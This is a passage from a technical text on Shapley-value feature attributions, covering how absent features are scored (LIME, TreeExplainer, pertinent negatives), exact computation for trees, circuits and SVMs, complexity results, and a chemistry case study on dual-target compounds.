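The prime marks x′ as a simplified input, a list of zeros and ones that records which features keep their values. A separate mapping turns it into an input for the model. A 1 means the feature has its value from the instance, whatever that value is, and a 0 means a stand-in replaces it. For the instance (1, 0) in the example, the simplified input is (1, 1), because both values are known. When every feature has a known value, x′ contains only ones and missingness does not apply to any feature.

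Lundberg and Lee's explanations add up the products φᵢx′ᵢ, where x′ᵢ is 0 if feature i has no known value, such as a blank field in a patient's record. The sum is then the same whatever the score φᵢ is, so local accuracy alone would allow any score for that feature. The missingness property sets the score to 0.

The literature words the property in a way that is easy to misread. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) applies it to features "missing" from the input x, which a reader with a fingerprint full of zeros could take to mean absent substructures. Lundberg and Lee (2017) say more clearly, in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, that 1 typically stands for an observed feature and 0 for an unknown one. Lecture slides from SLDS at LMU Munich, *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)*, likewise explain a missing feature as one with an imputed value. When a word does not occur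 in a message, its absence is observed, so the feature is not missing in this sense.

Some restatements also change the content. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines missingness as requiring a score of 0 whenever a feature equals its reference value. This holds in the baseline game, where an all-zero reference gives every absent feature a 0. The marginal game has no single reference value, and in the linear example the absent feature gets 1.2 even though it has the same value in 60% of the background inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives a version that it calls clearer, in which a feature gets 0 if adding it to a coalition never changes the output. This is the null player axiom in different notation, and it is the right test for an absent feature.

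### Text explainers that score only the words present

Many explanations of text classifiers leave out absent words because they only remove words that the document contains. The best-known method is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes its default procedure. For a document with d distinct words, LIME draws a number between 1 and d, picks that many of the words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It repeats this 5,000 times and runs the classifier on each shortened copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies with fewer deletions, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores.

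LIME's copies contain only words from the document, so the linear model has d coefficients, one for each word in the document, and none for the rest of the vocabulary. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes the linear model as trained on the "presence / absence of words", but an absent word there is one that LIME has deleted from a copy. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still describes deletion as the usual way to apply LIME to text.

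One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test classifiers outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a review that contains "about" but neither of the other two words, the output is 0 and no deletion can change it, so every LIME coefficient is also 0. In the marginal game, "food" and "everything" both get negative scores as long as some background reviews contain them. These scores identify the words whose absence keeps the output at 0, which the LIME coefficients don't.

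For linear classifiers, Mardaoui and Garreau derive that a word's LIME score is approximately 1.36 times its weight times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. The factor exceeds 1 because the values are normalised, so deleting some words raises the values of the others. Apart from that factor, the formula is the Shapley value for a zero baseline, wᵢxᵢ. It omits the subtraction of the mean that gives absent features their scores in the marginal game.

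Shapley values computed by deleting words also cannot score a word that the text lacks. LIME has this limitation for text but not for tables. For tables, as Mardaoui and Garreau note, it obtains its features by dividing the values in the dataset into ranges. A column can therefore get a coefficient even if the instance has a 0 in it.

### Absent substructures in dual-target compounds

Chemists have used the scores of absent features. In *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*, Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021) looked for substructures that distinguish compounds active against two given proteins from compounds with known activity against only one of them. They studied two pairs of proteins involved in diseases of the central nervous system. One pair was the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the A2a adenosine receptor,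 and the other was monoamine oxidase B and the enzyme acetylcholinesterase.

For each pair, they trained random forests on a fingerprint in which every substructure has its own position. They used balanced forests because dual-target compounds were so rare. In a balanced forest, each tree learns from a sample in which the larger class is reduced to the size of the smaller one. They trained on half of the compounds and tested on the other half. Balanced accuracy in the table is the proportion of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the two classes and ten trials. The last two rows come from a single trial.

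| | With the A2a receptor | With acetylcholinesterase |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-target compounds | 52 | 70 |
| Single-target compounds | 5,498 | 3,646 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy when applied to the other pair | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Dual-target test compounds recognised | 23 of 26 | 31 of 35 |
| Single-target test compounds labelled dual-target | 85 of 2,749 | 164 of 1,824 |

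The forests failed on each other's pair, so what each had learned was specific to its own two proteins. The balanced accuracy also doesn't show that many positive predictions were false. Of the 108 test compounds that the forest for the A2a pair labelled dual-target, only 23 had recorded activity against both proteins.

Feldmann and colleagues then scored every feature of each correctly predicted compound with TreeExplainer, an exact algorithm for trees. They used its path-dependent version, which handles left-out features using the number of training compounds that reached each branch of a tree. For each compound, they summed the scores of present and absent features separately. Present features accounted for most of the predictions of dual-target activity, and absent features for most of the predictions of single-target activity. The pattern was much the same for both pairs of proteins.

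They combined the two observations to define a signature feature of the dual-target class as one that is present in dual-target compounds and absent from single-target compounds, and whose presence and absence both contribute strongly to correct predictions. To find candidates, they took the five present features with the highest scores in each correctly predicted dual-target compound, about a tenth of the features such a compound typically has. They kept the ten that occurred most often across the dual-target compounds. For the A2a pair, 44 of the 52 dual-target compounds contained at least three of these ten features, and the forest classified all 44 correctly. It misclassified three of the eight compounds that contained none of them.

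Many of the features overlapped and outlined a single substructure, caffeine. Feldmann and colleagues also took the features whose absence had determined the predictions for single-target compounds and marked them on dual-target compounds, which again produced the whole caffeine structure. For the other pair of proteins, the highest-scoring features mostly outlined a form of coumarin, which occurs in 32 of the 70 dual-target compounds. Earlier publications had reported that caffeine derivatives act on the first pair of proteins and coumarin derivatives on the second.

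This is persuasive evidence of what the forest relies on, but weaker evidence of what makes a compound active against two proteins. Caffeine occurs in 27 of the 52 dual-target compounds and in 135 of the 5,498 single-target ones, and the forest labelled nearly all of those 135 as dual-target. The analysis covered only correct predictions, so it left out most of the compounds that count against caffeine as a signature of dual-target activity. Feldmann and colleagues suspect that many of the 135 had never been tested against both proteins, and they found records of weak activity against the second protein for 17 of them.

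The large contribution of absent features is also partly due to the balanced training. Caffeine has a frequency of about 27% when the two classes are weighted equally, compared with about 3% in the data as collected. If the forest were a linear model, the formula −wᵢpᵢ would make the score for lacking caffeine about nine times as large in the balanced case. A forest is not linear, but its scores also start from an average output, and balancing raises that average to about 0.5. The output for a single-target compound is then far below the average, and a feature it lacks can account for much of the difference.

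### Whether this sets Shapley values apart

Feldmann and colleagues write that the ability to quantify the contributions of present and absent features "sets the approach apart" from other, model-dependent techniques for weighting features. This is not true of model-dependent techniques in general, but it is true of those that give each feature one weight for the whole model, because that weight does not distinguish between compounds that have the feature and compounds that lack it.

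A method for decision trees named after Ando Saabas, which the software package XGBoost uses, provides a counterexample. It follows an instance through a tree and records how the average output changes at each test. The tested feature gets the change as its score, whether the instance has a 1 or a 0 for that feature. Suppose a tree computes the mail filter from the start of this section and tests "invoice" first. For the message that contains only "invoice", the average output goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 1, so the absent word "meeting" gets 0.4. If the tree tests "meeting" first, the absent word gets 0.2.

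The Shapley value of "meeting" in the marginal game is 0.3, the mean of 0.4 and 0.2. Shapley values average over all orders of the features. Lundberg and Lee describe the Saabas method as similar to using only one order, the one in which the tree tests the features. They show that using a single order can lower a feature's score when a model changes to rely more on that feature. Shapley values avoid this inconsistency, but both methods score absent features.

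Lundberg and Lee describe DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that scores each input by the effect of its difference from a reference value that the user chooses. An absent feature can get a nonzero score whenever its reference value is not 0. They also note that an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all references fixed at zero. In that case, an absent feature gets a score of 0, as it does with Shapley values under an all-zero baseline. In all these methods, an absent feature's possible score depends on the reference with which the method compares the instance. Exact methods for support vector machines treat left-out features differently.

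### Pertinent negatives

Another approach looks for pertinent negatives, which are features whose absence is necessary for a prediction. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) took the idea from medicine in *Explanations based on the Missing*. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but if the patient has no sputum and no chills, a doctor will most likely diagnose flu. Sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives in this diagnosis. Pertinent positives are factors whose presence is enough to justify it.

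To find pertinent negatives for a neural network, Dhurandhar and colleagues search for a small addition δ to the instance x₀ that changes the predicted class:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,f^{\text{neg}}(x_0,\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-AE(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The function f^neg is the score of the original class minus the highest score among the other classes, with a chosen lower limit, so minimising it moves the prediction towards another class. The next two terms keep the addition small and confine it to few features. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs. It reproduces unrealistic inputs badly, so this term steers the search away from them. The search may only add to the instance. In one example, a network recognises a handwritten 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn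 the 3 into a 5.

Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives, which are part of the case for the predicted class, from features with negative scores, which count against it. An absent feature with a positive Shapley value for the predicted class is also part of the case for that class, but not every such feature is a pertinent negative, or vice versa. Suppose a classifier assigns an instance to the positive class if the linear score 2x₁ − 3x₂ is above 0. Adding feature 2 to the instance (1, 0) lowers the score from 2 to −1 and changes the class, so feature 2 is a pertinent negative. If its weight were −1.5, adding it would lower the score only to 0.5 and leave the class unchanged, so it would no longer be a pertinent negative. Its marginal Shapley value would still be 0.6 if 40% of background inputs had the feature. If no background input had it, its marginal value would be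 0 even with the weight of −3, although adding it would still change the class.

A Shapley value measures how far an absence moves the output from its average, while a pertinent negative identifies an absence on which the decision depends. Pertinent negatives need no background data in the score itself, but they depend on how the features are coded. Dhurandhar and colleagues treat a pixel value of 0 as no signal and allow only additions to it. Recoding feature 2 as its negation gives the instance a 1 in that position, which the search for pertinent negatives can no longer change.

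### Working with thousands of absences

A dual-target compound in the A2a study typically has 47 present features. In a fingerprint with 2,048 positions, like the one Siemers and Bajorath used, such a compound would have about 2,000 absent features. Their scores can each be tiny and still add up. If 2,000 absent features each had a score of −0.0002, together they would lower the predicted probability by 0.4, but a chart of the ten largest scores would show none of them.

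The usual remedy is to report two cumulative Shapley values, which are the sums of the scores over the present features and over the absent ones. Siemers and Bajorath compared their two kinds of classifier this way. But a sum near 0 can mean either that the absences hardly matter or that large positive and negative scores cancel. Feldmann and colleagues found that the absent features in the dual-target compounds that contain caffeine had small positive and negative scores that nearly cancelled. An auditor can't distinguish this from cancellation between large scores using the sum alone, so it helps to report the sums of the positive and negative scores separately.

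The score of a single absent feature is also hard to interpret. As many as seven overlapping features mark caffeine in one compound, so the credit for its absence can be spread over several positions. Some of those positions may be 1 even though caffeine as a whole is absent. For example, 16% of the correctly predicted single-target compounds contain caffeine's purine ring. If the software folds several substructures into one position, a 0 there means the compound has none of them, and the score does not show which one mattered.

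An explainer can highlight a word in a message or colour the atoms of a substructure, but it can't mark an absent feature on the instance. Feldmann and colleagues instead drew the absent features of single-target compounds on dual-target compounds that have them. This works if the features form a recognisable structure in the other class. They did for caffeine, but for thiazine, another ring structure that the analysis had picked out, the absent features marked only one small group of atoms. Because the drawing shows a different compound, an auditor who wants to explain a single prediction still needs the list of absent features and their scores.

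## Computing exact values by enumeration, for linear models and for trees

The most direct way to compute exact Shapley values is to work out the worth of every coalition. A classifier with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions. These worths are enough to score all n features, because every marginal contribution is the difference between two of them.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, print the whole calculation for a small decision tree. The tree has four binary features and outputs 1 if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. Their instance lacks all four features, so the output is 0. They use the uniform game, in which the average output is 3/16. Learning that feature 1 is absent raises the expected output by 3/16 if nothing else is known, by 1/4 if one or two of the other features are known (six coalitions), and by nothing if all three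 are known. Its score is therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{3}{16}+6\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac14\cdot 0=\tfrac{11}{64}\approx 0.172$$

The other three features get about −0.120 each, and the four scores add up to −3/16, the difference between the output and its average.

Sixteen worths fit on a page, but each additional feature doubles the number. The running times below assume a computer that evaluates the classifier a million times a second.

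| Features | Coalitions | Time with one baseline | Time with 100 background rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 18 minutes | 30 hours |
| 2,048 | about 3.2 × 10⁶¹⁶ | out of reach | out of reach |

In the baseline and marginal games, an auditor can leave out any feature that the classifier never uses, since it is a null player. For a single tree that tests 12 positions of a 2,048-position fingerprint, the auditor needs to evaluate only 4,096 coalitions. A forest usually tests too many positions for this to make enumeration practical.

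### Estimates from a sample of coalitions

Beyond about 30 features, a method that can only run the classifier has to rely on sampling. Permutation sampling draws random orders of the features, adds the features one at a time in each order, and averages each feature's marginal contributions. The average is correct in expectation, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the glove game, the owner of a right glove adds a dollar in one order out of six and nothing in the others, so the true share is about 0.167. An estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of about 0.037, and reducing that to a tenth takes 10,000 orders.

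Small scores are much harder to estimate. Suppose the absence of a substructure lowers a predicted probability by 0.2 in one order out of a thousand and has no effect in the rest. Its Shapley value is −0.0002. Estimating this with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about 100,000 sampled orders, each requiring 2,049 worths if the fingerprint has 2,048 positions. The estimated scores can add up to the correct total even if the division between present and absent features is badly wrong, because the marginal contributions within any single order add up to that total.

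KernelSHAP replaces the average with a regression. It looks for the scores φ that minimise

$$\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\neq N}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2$$

subject to the condition that they add up to v(N) − v(∅). With these weights, the solution is the exact Shapley values if the sum covers every coalition. In practice KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample, and the scores vary with the coalitions that happen to be in it. For 2,048 features, it needs more than 2,000 coalitions before the regression has a unique solution at all.

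Both methods usually estimate each coalition's worth from background data, which adds an error that sampling more coalitions does not reduce. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that KernelSHAP typically computes the marginal game, not the conditional one that defines SHAP values. Chen and colleagues describe the general trade-off between estimators that work for any model, which are flexible but random, and methods built for one kind of model, which are much faster.

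### A decision tree, leaf by leaf

The marginal Shapley values of a linear score have the closed form wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), so computing them requires no sampling. Trees have no formula that short, but whether an input reaches a given leaf depends only on the few features tested on the path to it. Lundberg and Lee's Tree SHAP algorithm, now part of TreeExplainer, relies on this.

Take the mail filter again, which flags a message if it contains "invoice" but not "meeting". This time the two words are not independent in the 100 training messages:

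| | Without "meeting" | With "meeting" |
|---|---|---|
| With "invoice" | 30 | 20 |
| Without "invoice" | 10 | 40 |

A tree with two splits can compute the filter by testing for "invoice" first. Messages without the word end in a leaf with output 0. The others are tested for "meeting" and end in a leaf with output 1 if that word is absent, or another leaf with output 0 if it is present. The instance contains only "invoice", so it reaches the leaf with output 1.

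The path-dependent version of the algorithm computes the worth of a coalition by passing the instance down the tree. If a test uses a known feature, the instance takes the branch that fits its value. Otherwise, it splits between both branches in proportion to the training messages that took each one. The worth is the average of the leaf outputs, weighted by the fraction of the instance that reaches each leaf. Half of the training messages contain "invoice", and 60% of those lack "meeting", so the fraction that reaches the leaf with output 1 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the empty coalition, 0.6 if "invoice" is known, 0.5 if "meeting" is known and 1 if both are.

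Repeating this for every coalition takes time proportional to TL2ⁿ for T trees with up to L leaves each. Tree SHAP gets the same scores in one pass by following all coalitions at once. For each feature j on the path to a leaf, it stores oⱼ, which is 1 if the instance's value leads along the path and 0 otherwise, and zⱼ, the proportion of training examples at that test that take the path's branch. The fraction of the instance that reaches the leaf under a given coalition is the product of oⱼ over the known features on the path and zⱼ over the left-out ones. Features that the path does not test are null players for that leaf.

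If P is the set of d features on the path and u is the leaf's output, the leaf adds the following amount to the score of feature i:

$$u\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\prod_{j\in S}o_j\prod_{j\in P\setminus(S\cup\{i\})}z_j$$

The sum still runs over 2ᵈ⁻¹ coalitions, but the Shapley weight depends only on the size of S. It is therefore enough to know the total of the products for each size. These totals are the coefficients of a polynomial with one factor zⱼ + oⱼt for each feature on the path. For the leaf with output 1,

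$$(0.5+t)(0.6+t)=0.3+1.1\,t+t^2$$

where 0.3 belongs to the empty coalition, 1.1 is the sum for the two one-word coalitions, and 1 belongs to the full coalition.

On the way down the tree, the EXTEND step multiplies in one factor per test. At the leaf, the UNWIND step removes the factor of the feature being scored. Removing the factor for "invoice" leaves 0.6 + t. Both coalition sizes have weight 1/2, so the weighted sum of the coefficients is 0.8 and the score is 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.4. Removing the factor for "meeting" leaves 0.5 + t, and the score for its absence is (1 − 0.6) × 0.75 = 0.3. If a path tests the same feature twice, UNWIND removes the earlier factor so that a combined one can replace it.

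The other two leaves add nothing because their outputs are 0. If messages without "invoice" ended in a leaf with output 0.2 instead, that leaf would change the score of "invoice" by 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.1, because the instance reaches it with weight 0 when "invoice" is known and weight 0.5 when "invoice" is left out. The score of "meeting" would stay the same because the path to that leaf does not test "meeting".

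Each UNWIND takes time proportional to the path length, and each leaf needs one UNWIND for every feature on its path, so the total time is proportional to TLD², where D is the maximum depth. For a forest of 500 trees with 100 leaves each and a depth of 10, this is about 5 million steps per instance, whether the fingerprint has 200 positions or 2,048. Lundberg and Lee report that their implementation for XGBoost explains predictions from models with thousands of trees and hundreds of inputs in a fraction of a second.

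### Two versions of TreeExplainer, two games

A later version of TreeExplainer, usually called interventional, computes the marginal game. It compares the instance with one background row at a time and sorts the features on the path to each leaf into four cases. If only the instance's value leads along the path, the feature must be in the coalition to reach the leaf. If only the row's value does, the feature must be left out. If both values do, the feature makes no difference, and if neither does, no coalition reaches the leaf.

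Suppose that a features have to be in and b have to be left out. A feature that has to be in makes the difference only in those orders where it arrives after the other a − 1 and before all b. A leaf with output u therefore adds

$$u\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

to its score. By the same reasoning, the leaf subtracts u·a!(b − 1)!/(a + b)! from the score of each feature that has to be left out.

In the mail example, a background message with "meeting" but without "invoice" differs from the instance in both words, and the tree reaches the leaf with output 1 only if both are in the coalition. For these messages, which make up 40% of the data, "invoice" and the absence of "meeting" each get a credit of 1/2. For the 20% with both words, the absence of "meeting" gets a credit of 1, and for the 10% with neither word, "invoice" does. The averages are 0.3 for "invoice" and 0.4 for the absence of "meeting",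 the reverse of the path-dependent scores. This version processes each background row separately, so its running time grows with the number of rows.

The next table compares these scores with those from the conditional game, and with the path-dependent scores of a tree that tests "meeting" first:

| | Path-dependent, "invoice" tested first | Path-dependent, "meeting" tested first | Marginal | Conditional |
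|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "invoice" known | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "meeting" known | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of "invoice" | 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| Score of "meeting" | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.4 | 0.425 |

The two trees make the same prediction for every possible message, but their path-dependent scores differ widely. The training proportions at a test come only from the examples that reach it. The worth matches the conditional game if the tree tests the known word first, and the marginal game if it tests that word second. Path-dependent scores therefore depend partly on the tree's layout. In a forest, the trees test features in different orders, which may average out some of this effect. The caffeine scores of Feldmann and colleagues are path-dependent.

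Lundberg and Lee presented the path-dependent algorithm as an exact solution for the conditional game. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample. It also proves that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no corrected version of the algorithm could be both exact and fast for all trees when the conditional game uses the distribution of a finite dataset.

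### Where exact computation is hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, such as deciding whether any input makes a given logical formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the inputs that make the formula true.

By the efficiency axiom, an instance's Shapley values add up to the classifier's output for that instance minus its average output. If the classifier outputs 0 or 1 and left-out features take both values equally often, the average is the number of accepted inputs divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features. Anyone who can compute these values quickly can therefore also quickly count the accepted inputs. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues conclude in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic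 and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) that computing the values is at least as hard as counting for any class of such classifiers that meets a mild condition.

They then identify a large class for which both are easy, deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit combines binary features through AND, OR and NOT gates. It is decomposable if the inputs to each AND gate share no features, and deterministic if no two inputs to an OR gate can be true at once. Their example circuit accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or, lacking one, has both a new framework and nice applications. The condition "lacking one" makes the circuit deterministic because it prevents both alternatives from being true at once.

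Their algorithm counts, for each number ℓ, the accepted inputs that agree with the instance in exactly ℓ features. These counts can be built up gate by gate. The alternatives at an OR gate don't overlap, so their counts add up. The parts joined by an AND gate concern different features, so their counts can be multiplied. If c_ℓ is the count for ℓ, the worths of all coalitions of size k add up to

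$$\sum_{|S|=k}v(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-k}}\sum_{\ell}\binom{\ell}{k}\,c_\ell$$

because an input that agrees with the instance in ℓ features is consistent with every coalition drawn from those ℓ. Take a paper that has everything except a new framework. Of the five kinds of paper that the circuit accepts, two agree with it in two features, two in three and one in all four. The worths of the four one-feature coalitions therefore add up to (2·2 + 2·3 + 1·4)/8 = 1.75. To score a feature, the algorithm takes such sums from two copies of the circuit, one with the feature fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0. The scores for this paper are about 0.401 for following the guidelines, 0.318 for the deep result, 0.026 for the applications and −0.057 for the absent new framework.

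The result covers independent binary features, each with its own probability of being 1, and classifiers that output 0 or 1. Dropping either determinism or decomposability makes the problem #P-hard. Binary decision trees are a special case of these circuits, which can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree. A longer paper, *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), extends the algorithm to features with more than two values. It also shows that even comparing features' scores is intractable for rules written as an OR of ANDs.

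Some other classifiers can first be translated into such a circuit, as *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) does for binary neural networks. The translation is then the hard part, and Arenas and colleagues warn that it can take a lot of computation.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved a more general result for independent features. For any model, computing the Shapley values is exactly as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as computing the model's expected output. One direction follows from efficiency, as above. For the other, let v_k be the sum of the worths of all coalitions of size k, and let p be the probability that a binary feature has the instance's value. Raising each p to (p + z)/(1 + z), for some positive number z, gives a new expected output E_z[f], and

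$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}z^k\,v_k=(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[f]$$

Repeating this for n + 1 values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine the n + 1 unknown sums. For one feature out of 2,048, the method needs 4,096 expected outputs instead of 2²⁰⁴⁸ worths.

Expected outputs are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and the circuits above. Computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units, even with independent features. When features depend on one another, the conditional game becomes hard to compute for far simpler models. Van den Broeck and colleagues show this for trivial classifiers when the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, where they are independent only within each class.

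Marzouk and colleagues extended the map to the other games. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard or worse.

| Model and output | Baseline game | Marginal game | Conditional game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, a decision tree, or a tree ensemble with a numerical output | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial if features are independent, otherwise hard in general |
| Tree ensemble that outputs a class label | Hard | Hard | Hard |
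| Neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The polynomial-time results for the marginal game hold for independent features, for a finite background sample, and for a hidden Markov model, which generates the features one after another from an unobserved state. The hidden Markov model includes the other two as special cases. TreeExplainer handles only finite samples. The conditional game is easy to compute only when the features are independent, and in that case it is the same as the marginal game.

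Forests appear in both of the upper rows. A forest's output is numerical if it averages its trees' probabilities or reports the proportion of trees voting for a class. If the forest reports only the majority class, the scores can no longer be computed tree by tree and averaged, and the problem becomes hard. These results all describe the worst case as models grow. With 15 features, an auditor can still enumerate every coalition for any model in the table.

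### SHAP's estimates against exact values

Exact values computed from circuits can be used to test the estimates. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) trained a decision tree on each of six public datasets with binary features and labels. They converted the trees to deterministic decomposable circuits and computed the exact values for a uniform distribution of inputs. They then ran the public SHAP package on inputs drawn uniformly at random, so that both calculations used the same distribution.

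The SHAP values never equalled the exact ones, so they compared the rankings, counting the pairs of features that SHAP put in the wrong order. The table groups the datasets by number of features:

| Features | Pairs per instance | Instances | No wrong pairs | At most 4 wrong | At most 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 128 | 50 | 124 | 128 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,024 | 63 | 516 | 946 |
| 10 | 45 | 2,048 | 0 | 301 | 1,960 |
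| All | | 3,200 | 113 | 941 | 3,034 |

SHAP reproduced the exact ranking for only 3.5% of the instances, and more than 70% had over four pairs of features in the wrong order. This is a poor result for problems with so few features, since even ten features give only 1,024 coalitions, few enough for KernelSHAP to evaluate them all.

The cause of the errors is unclear, though, because the paper does not state which of the package's explainers produced the values or how many inputs it sampled. Counting wrongly ordered pairs also ignores the size of the errors. Several of the datasets follow rules in which many features have the same role, so some exact scores are probably equal or nearly equal, and a tiny error can put such a pair in the wrong order.

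In these experiments, SHAP's ranking was clearly related to the exact one, unless a large share of the pairs were ties. A random ranking of ten features would get 22 or 23 of the 45 pairs wrong on average, and SHAP got at most 12 wrong in 96% of those instances. These counts do not support Marques-Silva and Huang's later statement that the experiments suggest "little to no correlation" between SHAP's results and exact values. The experiments still give an auditor good reason to check estimated rankings against exact values on a small model before relying on estimates for a large one.

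### What "exact" leaves open

An exact algorithm removes the error from sampling coalitions, but it does not settle which game to play.

The exact algorithm also takes the background sample as given. For the classifier f = x₁, where half of the population has feature 1, a random background of 100 inputs gives the marginal score a standard error of 0.05, even when the score is computed exactly. The path-dependent version needs no separate background, but it uses proportions from the training examples in the tree. These proportions also have sampling error, and they reflect any rebalancing of the classes.

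The auditor must also decide which output to explain. Consider a logistic regression whose log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes, are −2 + 3x₁ + 1.5x₂. It assigns the positive label if the log odds are above 0. For the instance (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the exact scores are:

| Output explained | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
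| Log odds | 3 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 0.579 | 0.226 |
| Class label | 1 | 0 |

In log odds, feature 2 gets a third of the credit. In probability it gets 28%, and for the label it gets none, because feature 1 alone determines which side of the boundary the instance falls on. The choice of output also affects how hard the Shapley values are to compute. The log odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features, so their Shapley values have the closed form, but computing exact values for its probabilities is #P-hard in general, even with independent features. Boosted tree classifiers such as XGBoost usually add up their trees' outputs to give log odds, so TreeExplainer's leaf-by-leaf sums are exact for log odds but not for the probability, which is not a sum over trees.

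## Exact values for support vector machines

A support vector machine has no leaves to add up, but its output is also a sum. Training selects a limited number of training instances close to the boundary, the support vectors, and gives each a weight. The output for an instance x comes from comparing it with each of them:

$$\text{dist}(x)=b+\sum_n y_n w_n K(x,V_n)$$

Here Vₙ is a support vector, yₙ is its label (1 or −1), wₙ is its weight, K is the kernel and b is a constant. By additivity, an auditor can treat each kernel value K(x, Vₙ) as a separate game. If φᵢ,ₙ is the score of feature i in that game, its score for the whole machine is

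$$\phi_i=\sum_n y_n w_n\,\phi_{i,n}$$

The constant b is not attributed to any feature. The remaining step is to divide the similarity between the binary input vector and each binary support vector among their features.

*Calculation of exact Shapley values for support vector machines with Tanimoto kernel* (Feldmann and Bajorath, 2022) introduced SVETA, which handles a similarity measure that chemists commonly use. *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models* (Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath, 2023) introduced SVERAD, which handles the more widely used radial basis function (RBF) kernel. To leave a feature out, both methods delete it from the instance and the support vector and compute the kernel on the remaining features, so they need no replacement value or background data.

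### SVERAD and the RBF kernel

The RBF kernel is

$$K(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. In binary vectors, each feature on which the two differ adds 1 to the squared distance, and all other features add nothing. Let I be the number of features that both vectors have, D the number that exactly one of them has, and U = I + D. The kernel value is then e^(−γD).

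A coalition with i shared and d differing features is worth e^(−γd), whichever features they are. The exception is the empty coalition, whose worth Mastropietro and colleagues set to 0 to conform to the usual definition of a game. The kernel would give it a value of 1, because two vectors with no features are at distance 0.

A shared feature leaves the distance unchanged, so it adds nothing to the worth of a nonempty coalition. Adding it to the empty coalition raises the worth from 0 to 1. With U features, each comes first in 1/U of the orderings, so every shared feature has a Shapley value of 1/U.

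A differing feature needs a longer sum. Among the other features, there are $\binom{I}{i}\binom{D-1}{d}$ coalitions with i shared and d differing members, and they all have the same worth and the same Shapley weight. The sum over all coalitions therefore reduces to a sum over the possible pairs of i and d:

$$\phi_{\text{diff}}=\sum_{i=0}^{I}\sum_{d=0}^{D-1}\binom{I}{i}\binom{D-1}{d}\frac{(i+d)!\,(U-i-d-1)!}{U!}\,\bigl[v(i,d+1)-v(i,d)\bigr]$$

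with v(0, 0) = 0 and v(i, d) = e^(−γd) otherwise.

Mastropietro and colleagues work through the vectors x = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and y = (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) with σ = 1. Features 1 and 4 are shared, features 3 and 5 differ, and neither vector has feature 2. The kernel value is e⁻¹ = 0.368, and each shared feature gets 1/4. The score of feature 3 comes from these coalitions:

| Already in the coalition | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Change in worth | Contribution |
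|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1/4 | 0.607 | 0.1516 |
| Feature 5 | 1 | 1/12 | −0.239 | −0.0199 |
| One shared feature | 2 | 1/12 | −0.393 | −0.0656 |
| One shared feature and feature 5 | 2 | 1/12 | −0.239 | −0.0398 |
| Both shared features | 1 | 1/12 | −0.393 | −0.0328 |
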